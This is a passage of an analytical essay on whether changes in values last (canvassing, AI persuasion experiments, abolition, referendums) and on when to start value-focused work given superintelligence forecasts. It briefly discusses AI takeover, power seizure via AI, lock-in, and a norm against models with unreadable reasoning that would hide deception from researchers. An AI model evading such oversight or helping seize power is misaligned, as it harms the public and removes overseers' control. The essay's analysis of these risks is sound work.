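The conversation about transgender people made voters about ten points warmer towards them on a scale from 0 to 100, more than the average American warmed towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The difference was still there three months later, when 385 people answered the last survey. Support for a law against discrimination also rose by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but only once the survey included a definition of "transgender". Broockman and Kalla then showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups at first, but by the last survey the advertisement's effect had disappeared, while the conversation's effect remained.

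Later experiments found much smaller effects. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), the same researchers tested the method with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. Attitudes to unauthorised immigrants improved by 0.08 standard deviations, and the improvement lasted at least four months. In the two experiments about transgender people, attitudes improved by 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations. An effect of 0.08 means there is only about a 52% chance that a random person who had the conversation would be more accepting than a random person who hadn't. Conversations about immigration that used arguments without stories had no effect.

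Even this has little or no lasting effect on some issues. The Assembly, a news outlet in North Carolina, reports that Broockman and Kalla found no effect in the one experiment they ran on abortion. Canvassers who argued for jailing fewer people changed minds for a week, but the effect was limited after people heard the other side and after six months.

A small, lasting change in many people can still decide a close vote, but it can't offset a national trend. While researchers showed that volunteer canvassers could make voters kinder to transgender people, Americans as a whole became less accepting, probably because politicians and the media reached far more people than the canvassers did.

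### Moral arguments and lunch

Arguments worked better in a philosophy class, where students could discuss them. In 2020 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published an experiment with 1,332 students at a Californian university. Half read an article about the ethics of eating meat, and the rest read one about giving to charity. Each group could also watch a video, and then discussed its topic with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes.

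Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

This is unusually good evidence because receipts don't depend on what students want a researcher to hear. It also shows that a change in opinion may have little effect on behaviour, since most of the students who now called factory-farmed meat unethical presumably kept buying some. The receipts covered only the weeks around the class. In a separate experiment by the economist Andrew Jalil and colleagues, students who heard a talk about meat, health and the climate ate less meat for three years. But they may have done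 so only for their health, in which case their values needn't have changed.

### When AI does the persuading

AI might make deep canvassing cheap enough to reach everyone. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could reduce anti-transgender prejudice, and noted that campaigns already contact voters by text message and social media.

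In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues assigned 1,108 Americans to talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. Talking about immigration reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and raised support for friendlier policies by 0.14. As with human canvassers, stories seemed to matter more than information. Views changed most in conversations where the AI asked about the person's own experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI told them about a particular immigrant.

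The effect was still detectable five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, puts it at 30–40% of its original size by then. In British experiments on political opinions with nearly 77,000 people in all, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 36–42% of the effect of AI conversations remained after a month. So AI conversations seem to match human ones at first, but there is no sign yet that their effects hold as steady as those of human canvassing did.

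AI may be better at changing factual beliefs than moral views. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that used evidence to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not rebounded two months later. Evidence can show that a factual claim is wrong, but it often can't do the same for a moral view. Still, some political attitudes respond to argument. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), chatbots argued against the most polarised views of 1,035 people across two experiments, and the people became less extreme on those issues.

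The table puts these results next to each other. The effects are on different scales, so only the last two columns are directly comparable.

| Experiment | What changed | Size | Last follow-up | Still there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing in Miami | Attitude | About 10 points out of 100 | 3 months | Yes |
| Canvassing on immigration | Attitude | 0.08 standard deviations | At least 4 months | Yes |
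| Class on meat ethics | Behaviour | 52% to 45% of purchases | Weeks | Yes |
| AI on immigration | Attitude | 0.12 standard deviations | 5 weeks | About a third |
| AI on conspiracy theories | Belief | About 20% | 2 months | Yes |

None of these experiments measured whether people's deeper values had changed, for example by checking whether someone who felt warmer towards immigrants also became more generous to other outsiders. The AI experiments also followed people for weeks, not years. The brief chatbot conversations about moral judgements and the eight weeks of hidden political argument described earlier have the same limit.

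### Do values return to where they were?

Even when a change in values lasts in individuals, it can disappear from their society. One view is that technology and economics determine the values a society tends to settle on. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argues that how a society gets its energy largely determines which values succeed in it. Farming societies needed hierarchy and often forced labour, so they came to approve of both, while societies that burn fossil fuels do better when people are freer and more equal. If Morris is right, campaigners can only speed up changes that the economy would have brought about anyway, and any other gains they make will fade.

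This would badly weaken the case for working on values now. Superintelligence would change the economy more than coal did, and the values that suited the new economy would replace any that campaigners had spread. The new values might well be worse, because an economy that runs on digital minds could reward people for not caring about those minds.

But values can outlast the economy that produced them. In 2013 the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that people whose ancestors farmed with ploughs have less equal views about men and women today. Ploughing took upper-body strength, so men did it, and women worked more at home. The views persist even among children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who have probably never farmed with one. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns that murdered their Jews during the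 Black Death were more antisemitic in the 1920s. The link was weaker in towns that had traded widely.

Both studies are consistent with a compromise view, in which technology pulls values towards an equilibrium so slowly that they may take centuries to reach it. In that case, it matters a great deal what values a population holds when something stops them from changing.

### Was abolition inevitable?

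The abolition of slavery is the main test case, because it was an enormous moral change and historians know a lot about it. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery once its Caribbean plantations were declining and industrial capitalism no longer needed them. If he was right, the campaigners mostly provided moral language for a decision made for economic reasons.

Later historians found that the timing doesn't fit an economic explanation of abolition. Seymour Drescher argued in 1977 that the British slave trade was profitable and growing when Parliament banned it in 1807. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that Britain then spent nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years suppressing other countries' slave trades, which is hard to explain as self-interest. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says he thinks abolition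 could easily have failed to happen, and that it depended heavily on an unusual campaign that began among Quakers. Industrialisation doesn't rule out forced labour, which Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used on a huge scale.

The best evidence that abolition was not a fluke is that slavery then became illegal almost everywhere. If it had been a fluke, some rich countries should still have legal slavery. But countries' decisions were not fully independent, because Britain used its navy, treaties and money to press others to follow it.

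Economic change probably made abolition easier without deciding when it would happen. If abolition was inevitable, campaigners may have changed only its timing, but a fifty-year delay would have mattered to the people who lived and died as slaves in those years, even if it looks small in the long run. And if the planters of 1800 had been about to get a superintelligence that could enforce their laws forever, the delay would have made slavery permanent. So even on the equilibrium view, speeding up an inevitable improvement can be very important.

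### Laws that outlive the vote

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured whether policy changes last by comparing proposals that narrowly passed in referendums with ones that narrowly failed. A proposal that 50.5% of a state's voters approve is much like one that 49.5% approve, except that it becomes law. Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900, where the vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, and checked which were in force later.

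A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Many of the failed policies became law in the first few years or decades, and then the gap stopped closing. One reason the gap narrowed early is that campaigners try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* that towns that narrowly rejected a plan to preserve land later held an average of about 0.5 more referendums than towns that narrowly approved such a plan.

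Freitas-Groff explains the gap by voters' attention rather than their values. Most people stopped thinking about the subject once the vote was over, so nobody changed the law even when it no longer matched public opinion. There was no evidence that people changed their minds because a law had passed. The gap was similar across subjects, whether liberals or conservatives had backed the policy, but it seemed smaller for policies like taxes, where politicians can settle for a smaller version.

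This suggests that writing a value into law is a good way to preserve its effects, even if public support for the value later weakens. Bad laws persist too. But a persistent law is weaker than a persistent value in one important way, because if public opinion turns strongly against the law, or someone powerful wants it gone, it will get attention again and can be repealed. Freitas-Groff guesses that culture is less persistent than policy, but is very uncertain. The evidence from ploughs suggests that at least some culture lasts much longer.

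### Would a change survive superintelligence?

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that history has been so changeable for particular reasons, and that advanced AI could remove them. History could then settle into a lasting state, even though it has been unpredictable so far. He is replying to people who doubt that anyone can improve the long-run future, who often say that the effects of today's work will fade, except for preventing extinction. For example, a law can survive a century of ordinary politics and still become irrelevant after a technological revolution.

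| What changes a society's values now | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Officials reinterpret or abandon the founders' rules | AI enforces the rules exactly as the founders meant them |
| Old people die and lose their power | People or digital minds live indefinitely |
| Children disagree with their parents | Parents and companies choose the next generation's preferences |
| People change their minds | People alter their own brains or code to fix a belief |
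| New technology upsets the powerful | Almost everything useful has already been invented |
| Countries and ideologies compete | One country or alliance dominates the rest |
| Stronger groups conquer weaker ones | Defence becomes permanently easier than attack |

In the first row, a government would train an AI to understand and uphold a constitution, give the AI control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. As later AIs learned and changed, officials could load a stored copy of the original to check that they still had the same aims. MacAskill compares this to being able to call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

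The American interviews make the next two rows more worrying. If adults rarely change their minds permanently, most moral change depends on new generations. A society whose members never died, and who designed their successors to agree with them, would then have little dissent even without suppressing it, and would lose its main source of progress.

Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can hold power for only ten years. It uses those years to secure another 20, then uses those 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power shrinks. If the government had a 10% chance of failing at every stage, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and would fall eventually. But if the risk halved each time, from 10% to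 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Past dictators' risk of losing power didn't keep shrinking, because they grew old.

MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. Overall, he estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variation in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

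His argument also challenges people who favour technical alignment because they think work on values will have no lasting effect. If AI took over, it would probably build a civilisation of its own. To say that this would be worse than a human civilisation, they have to predict how the values of whoever is in charge would affect the distant future, so they can't dismiss such predictions about human values as impossible. They could reasonably reply that all human futures are much more like each other than like an AI's, but this reply depends on the claim that most human futures would be about equally good, which MacAskill and Moorhouse dispute.

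A better objection is that lock-in would preserve the values of whoever held power at the time, so a campaign that had persuaded 70% of the public could have little effect if only a few people controlled the first superintelligence. The problem is worse if, as MacAskill thinks, dictators are more likely than other people to be sadists or psychopaths.

If the people in power changed their minds with AI's help, as supporters of deferral hope, today's values would not last, but the change would be for the better. This is less likely if those people have never had to defend their views to anyone, as MacAskill points out about dictators.

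It is also hard to tell in advance which changes will matter. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* describes MacAskill's arguments as surprisingly robust, but says that many of the projects he recommends would probably have no effect. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the United States Constitution may have shaped the future for an extremely long time, if the country that wins the race to superintelligence builds their ideals into its AI. But the framers also protected slavery, and an AI that enforced their constitution as they meant it would have protected slavery too.

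If lock-in does happen, a change in values only has to last until then, and be strong enough that people act on it when they write the rules. A conversation that loses two thirds of its effect in five weeks would be nearly useless unless it took place just before the decision. A law that usually lasts for decades might be enough. A more deeply held value would be safer than either, because it could survive a superintelligence that was good at persuasion, or a new economy that rewarded people for dropping it.

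### Rough lead times

An organisation can change its rules much faster than a country's people can change their values. After years of pressure from animal campaigners, McDonald's announced in 2015 that it would stop buying eggs from caged hens in the United States within ten years, and it finished about two years early. Its customers didn't have to care more about hens first. But organisations can also be slow when their members benefit from the old rule. The Philadelphia Quakers banned owning slaves 88 years after the first petition against slavery.

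| What has to change | Time until a large change | How well it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation's rules | Weeks to a few years if its leaders are willing, decades if its members resist | Often until new leaders or new incentives arrive |
| Public opinion on one issue | 10–30 years in a fast case, with no guarantee of success | Part of it can reverse within a few years |
| A society's general values | 40 years or more | Often generations, sometimes centuries |

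These are rough judgements from a few cases. The cases are mostly successes, because histories of how long a country took to adopt a value only cover values it did adopt.

They also leave out much of the early work. Gallup's figures start in 1996, but Americans had been organising for gay rights since at least the 1950s. An activist who started then would have waited about sixty years for majority support. Dating British abolition from the start of the national campaign in 1787 also leaves out early work, because Quakers had already been arguing about slavery for a century. Parliament banned the slave trade 20 years after the campaign began, and slavery in most of the empire 46 years after it began.

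AI could shorten some of these times by talking patiently with millions of people at once. But opponents of a change could use AI the same way, and the two campaigns might then largely cancel out. Quick change is most likely in the organisations that build AI, where a few people can rewrite a company's rules for its models in weeks, though their successors can rewrite them again.

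## When to start if nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive

A campaign that needs ten years to change public opinion will finish too late if superintelligence arrives in five, but a campaign that starts decades early may spend them on the wrong problem. Ord examined this trade-off in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay about threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential.

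His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant problems poorly, so someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may later learn that a different approach mattered more, or that other people would have done the work anyway.

Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by turning sooner. Training stays useful in all the years that follow. An hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later, because recruits find more recruits. But a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse. Some work also has to happen in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper. Ord is least sure how much this last reason matters, because the business examples he knows suggest a head start of only a couple of years.

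He thinks these effects could make specific research worth less than a tenth as much now as later, and work on growth or direction worth ten times as much. In 2014, the median expert in a survey he cites expected roughly human-level AI by 2040. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on building capacity and setting direction, and leaving most research on particular risks until after that.

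Nearsightedness affects some work on values much more than other work. In 2014 nobody could have drafted good rules for chatbots based on the Transformer, which researchers invented in 2017. But concern for animals or strangers would be useful whatever form AI took. In Ord's terms, this concern is a general-purpose resource, like money or political influence, and general-purpose resources are the best things to build early. Unfortunately, deep values are also among the slowest things to change.

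### Preparing for an early arrival

There is also a reason to do some direct work early. If AI arrives soon, only people working now can prepare for it, while many others will have time to prepare for a later arrival. Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, comparing work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years.

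He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. One more year of work then matters ten times as much if the total will be 100 years of work as it does if the total will be 1,000. The value of work on the soon problem, divided by the value of work on the later one, is the product of three ratios:

- how likely AI is to arrive soon rather than later;
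- how relevant today's work would be to each problem;
- how much total effort the later problem will receive compared with the soon one.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for three factors, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra hour of work was worth about three times as much if spent preparing for AI that arrives soon rather than later, even though AI was much less likely to arrive soon.

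A second model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone increases a growing field by 1% today, it stays 1% larger, so the benefit depends only on the probabilities and the amount of past work, not on how long the field has to grow. Under the median estimates, work on late arrival was then about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and tentatively concluded that people should pay more attention to early arrival.

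The conclusion depends heavily on the estimates. One researcher put the third ratio at 1.4 instead of 10, which would lower the first model's result from 3.3 to about 0.5. The inputs have also changed since 2015. The "soon" period ends in 2035, and many forecasters now think AI is at least as likely to arrive before then as in the following fifty years. If the first ratio were 1 and the others stayed the same, both models would favour the soon problem. But far more people now work on that problem, so the third ratio has probably fallen.

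The point about neglect is easier to apply than the numbers. If hardly anyone is deciding how an AI built in 2028 should treat digital minds, one more person could make a large difference to that decision. The same person may make much less difference by joining a fifty-year effort to improve moral education.

### The chance of finishing in time

Suppose a project has a lead time of *L* years and is worthless if transformative AI arrives before it is finished. If *F*(*L*) is the chance that transformative AI arrives within *L* years, the project's expected value is 1 − *F*(*L*) times what it would be if it were certain to finish in time.

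Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) uses writing a book as an example. It takes about five years for a book to be planned, written and published and to influence people. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He once thought there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, but now thinks that reasoning was mistaken.

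His median date for transformative AI is 2038, but he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between three and a hundred years from now. He thinks "we don't know" describes such a forecast better than any single year. Informed people still disagree widely, and most are very uncertain themselves.

Ord contrasts his view with that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. Ord reported in March 2026 that Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term. He gave 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after, and 24% for any later time. By these estimates, work that matures in January 2037, when the third term ends, keeps 24% of its value.

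| When the work takes effect | Share kept, Ord | Share kept, Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | About 90% | 72% |
| January 2033 | About 70% | 37% |
| January 2037 | About 55% | 24% |
| 2066 | About 25% | Under 10% |

The figures for Ord come from a smooth curve drawn through the dates he published. The two men also forecast slightly different things. Ord's threshold is AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress.

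The last row matters most for deep values, which often take forty years or more to change. A campaign to change them would keep only a quarter of its value, even on Ord's forecast. It could still be worthwhile if its full value were more than about four times that of a project sure to finish in time.

The same arithmetic applies to movements that grow. On Ord's forecast, the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived falls by about 6–7% a year between 2031 and 2038, so the expected value of a movement rises if it grows by more than about 7% a year. On Kokotajlo's forecast for the next presidential term, it would have to grow by about 18% a year. Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income, has grown to more than 10,000 members since Ord and MacAskill launched it in 2009. Young movements can grow by more than 18% a year for a while, but they don't sustain that rate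 forever.

### When a late finish still helps

A project that misses the deadline is usually still worth something. A campaign that aimed to get 80% of the country to oppose factory farming has achieved something if half the country has come to oppose it when transformative AI arrives. Suppose a campaign began in March 2026 and made steady progress until it finished in January 2037. If arrival dates are spread evenly within each presidential term, Kokotajlo's forecast implies that the campaign would on average be 54% complete when the AI arrived or the campaign ended, whichever came first. Ord's forecast implies about 77%. Both figures are much higher than the corresponding chance of finishing before the AI arrives.

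Steady progress is an optimistic assumption, though. Campaigns for new values often work for decades before most people notice them, and a law that falls one vote short protects nobody. The simple formula better describes campaigns like these.

Work can also take effect after transformative AI arrives. If a share *r* of a project's value survives when the AI comes first, the project keeps 1 − (1 − *r*) × *F*(*L*) of its value. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the project that matures in January 2037 keeps 62% of its value if *r* is 0.5, compared with 24% if *r* is 0.

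The right value of *r* depends on how quickly the most important choices become permanent. If people spend decades with a corrigible AI before deciding what to do with other planets, a campaign that ends in 2040 may finish early enough. If a small group takes control within weeks, almost nothing that comes later will matter. Ord expects a slower transition because even a brilliant new system might resemble a brilliant graduate. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), a July interview, he said such a system might need anywhere from six months to 20 years to learn jobs that depend on experience and trust. But a system without the experience to run a large company could still help someone seize power.

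### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Several forecasts became much shorter in November 2026, partly because of new work from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

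If that continued, AI could complete tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours) by about autumn 2028. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the measured horizons could plausibly be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace this would move the date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

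It is much less clear what such a date would mean. Ord points out that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to transformative AI. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, adds that the tasks used to measure time horizons were mostly well-specified software work, which is probably what AI does best. He also cites METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks a model has a 50% chance of completing, it always succeeds at a third, sometimes succeeds at a third, and never succeeds at the rest, so a company couldn't replace its whole staff with such a model. Wiblin recorded this in July, but METR's tests in November still found weaknesses in judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

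The other new evidence came from METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up its own development. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

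After reading it, Kokotajlo and his colleagues shortened their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's whole human research staff sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

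The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has advanced fastest. AI companies can test whether a change improves a model without needing to understand why. Automated researchers could therefore make rapid progress by trying huge numbers of ideas, even if they were poor at inventing new theories.

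Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that better software alone would set off such an explosion. In a discussion recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he called the evidence too weak for high confidence. Paul Christiano's forecast comes from Patel's description of it, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

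| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, July | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Erdil, November | AI better than any human expert before 2029, through an intelligence explosion | 10–20% |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Kokotajlo, November | AI better than any human expert before 2029, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% |
| Patel, November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
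| Christiano, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, without a slowdown | 1 in 3 |

Patel and the AI Futures Project both cite METR's study of Anthropic, so an error in it would affect both forecasts. Forecasts have also changed quickly before. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought useful AI agents were ten years away, but he reversed his view two months later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automating a company's software engineering from late 2029 to mid 2028, a change made in three months.

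The new evidence is still a good reason to plan for earlier dates than Ord's, which he last gave four months before METR's study. But even Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that society needs a serious plan whichever of them is right. A one-in-five chance of superintelligence before 2029, if taken seriously, is already enough reason to hurry.

### From public opinion to developers and institutions

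On Kokotajlo's November forecast, work that takes effect in January 2029 has less than an even chance of being in time. On the forecast Ord reported in March, the chance is 72%. That leaves little time for a campaign that needs ten or more years to change public opinion. Shorter timelines therefore favour work on decisions that companies and governments can make quickly, such as who may change a model's instructions, whether an AI adviser will challenge a selfish request, and whether choices about digital minds can be revised later.

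Fast changes can also be reversed before transformative AI arrives. Ord expects that if it arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field and a different government will be in power. Suppose a developer adopts a good rule in January 2029 and new managers drop it in January 2033. The rule matters only if transformative AI arrives between those dates. The chance of that is 35% on Kokotajlo's older forecast and about 20% on Ord's. On Ord's forecast, a change in public opinion that matured in 2037 and then lasted would be more than twice as likely as the rule to be in place when transformative AI arrives. People working on developers' rules therefore have reason to also make them hard to drop, for example by writing them into contracts or law.

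Moral change can also be fast if it only has to reach a small group. Ord argues that people who think about AI underestimate this. Around 1900, many intellectuals expected that societies would breed better humans once they learned how. Scientists have since gained much of that knowledge, but hardly any want to use it that way. Ord would like AI researchers to develop a similar aversion to training models to reason in ways that people can't read. Today's models often work through problems in ordinary language, which lets researchers look for signs of deception.

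Ord also compares this with the taboo on human cloning, but the comparison is too optimistic. Cloning a person would have disgraced scientists and earned them little money, and many countries banned it. A company that trained a more capable model whose reasoning people can't read could earn billions, and the public might not notice. A norm among researchers would probably need support from laws or agreements between companies.

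Work on wider public values can still be useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Voters can press a government to act within months when they already care about an issue. A campaign that draws on existing concern about children, jobs or animal cruelty needs much less time than one that first has to create the concern.

### Starting now or waiting

Ord thinks it would be a mistake to wait for the uncertainty about AI to clear, as people often do with uncertainty, because it probably won't clear until the events are under way. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date for superintelligence to a mayor who lives beside a volcano and picks whichever eruption forecast is easiest to act on. If some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect none for ten years, the mayor should prepare an evacuation now and also start building defences against the lava.

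Two better arguments for waiting are that we may learn what kind of AI will matter and who will control it, and that AI might make the work faster. But a team that starts early can also adopt the AI when it arrives. Suppose a six-year project could start in January 2027, and AI will let the same people work three times as fast from January 2029. A team that starts at once and then adopts the AI will finish in May 2030. A team that waits for the AI will finish in January 2031, and a team that starts at once but never changes its methods will finish in January 2033. Waiting makes sense only if the early work would be expensive or would mostly have to be redone.

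This kind of speed-up is likely for translating arguments, running surveys and drafting laws, but less likely for things that take calendar time, such as children growing up or citizens seeing whether a new institution treats them fairly. It is also uncertain whether AI can help with the moral questions themselves. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests, which fits the mixed results of the other tests of AI judgement described earlier.

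Some people hesitate because they fear AI will make years of their work pointless. Ord replies that feeling foolish afterwards doesn't show that the decision was wrong. A five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value to the chance of early AI, but that loss matters little if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

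The formula leaves out the possibility that early work on values does harm, not just wastes effort. A movement that predicts superintelligence in 2027 could lose credibility if it doesn't arrive, and people might then discount the movement's moral arguments too. Campaigners who compromise their principles to please the current government or the leading company may have done so for an institution that later loses its influence. Both risks are smaller for campaigners who state their uncertainty and whose case doesn't depend on a date.

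The case for starting now is strongest for work that is neglected, cannot be rushed and would be useful in many futures. Explaining why permanent commitments are dangerous is a good example, while a complete theory of how to share distant galaxies can probably wait.

### When to launch superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) addresses a related question, when to launch superintelligence. It compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by curing ageing and disease. Launching it immediately then gives them a longer expected life if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

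People can also wait for the launch to become safer, but some will die in the meantime. If remaining life expectancy is 40 years, about one person in forty dies each year. Waiting helps them only while an extra year reduces the risk of disaster by at least roughly that much. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Risk falls each year by | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
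|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | None | None |
| 10% of its level | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% of its level | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

In these cases, there is no reason to wait if progress is very slow, and no need to wait long if it is very fast. With a discount rate of 3% a year, which gives less weight to benefits further in the future, the 9.4 years becomes 11.3. If we also assume that life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, it falls to 6.7.

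Bostrom's paper doesn't settle when to start work on values. It considers only the interests of people already alive, leaving future generations and digital minds with moral status for other work. It counts only outcomes that kill people as disasters. By that standard, if a slaveholding society in 1800 had launched a superintelligence that cured every disease and kept slavery in place forever, the launch would have been a success. The model could assign the slaves a lower quality of life, but an average across the population still wouldn't show what happened to them.

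The model can be applied to values by replacing the risk of disaster with the risk that bad values become permanent. Deep values change slowly, so that risk might fall by only about 1% of its level each year. If only people alive today count, even a 50% risk would then not justify a delay. Counting future generations could change that conclusion, because a permanent mistake would harm far more people than a delay would. But work on values can start before the launch without delaying it, and if a long delay is unlikely or too harmful, that work has to be done in the years that remain.

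### A worked portfolio

Suppose a funder has ten million dollars for three projects:

- The short project persuades AI developers to adopt better rules for how their models give moral advice, and takes effect in January 2029.
- The medium project sets up public guardians who can object to irreversible decisions about animals and digital minds, and takes effect in January 2033.
- The long project is a campaign to widen the public's concern for those beings, and takes effect in January 2037.

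This example uses Cotton-Barratt's assumption that each doubling of a project's budget adds the same amount of value. If the project is in time and its effects last, each doubling adds 10 units for the short project, 15 for the medium one and 20 for the long one (invented numbers). The best share of the total budget for each project is then proportional to its units per doubling multiplied by its chance of being in time.

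| Project | Units if in time | Expected units, Ord | Expected units, Kokotajlo | Budget, Ord | Budget, Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 9.0 | 7.2 | $3.0 million | $4.1 million |
| Medium | 15 | 10.5 | 5.6 | $3.4 million | $3.2 million |
| Long | 20 | 11.0 | 4.8 | $3.6 million | $2.7 million |

The two forecasts rank the projects in opposite orders, but the budgets differ by only about a million dollars. Because returns diminish, neither forecast justifies spending everything on one project. If a funder can choose only one, the long project has to be worth about 1.6 times as much as the short one to be the better choice on Ord's forecast, and three times as much on Kokotajlo's.

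How much a project is worth if it finishes late can matter more than which forecast a funder uses. If the long campaign kept half its value when transformative AI came first, and the other two projects kept none, the campaign's share under Kokotajlo's forecast would rise from $2.7 million to about $4.9 million. A funder could therefore learn as much from studying how quickly decisions would become permanent after superintelligence as from following each new estimate of when it will arrive.

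Under Kokotajlo's November forecast, more money would go to the short project, and perhaps to something faster that could take effect in 2027. The funder also doesn't have to decide the whole budget now. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, the long project's chance of being in time rises from 24% to 33% on Kokotajlo's older forecast, and from about 55% to about 61% on Ord's. The funder could then give the long project more money, but only if someone has kept the campaign going since 2027.

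Ord recommends that individuals specialise, even if the portfolio as a whole covers every plausible arrival date. A researcher whom an AI company already trusts should probably work on its rules now. Someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it just because superintelligence might arrive in three. Ord thinks governments still give too little attention to early arrival, and that some of his colleagues in AI safety may be focusing on it too much. A new funder should therefore find out what others already fund before copying either column of the table.
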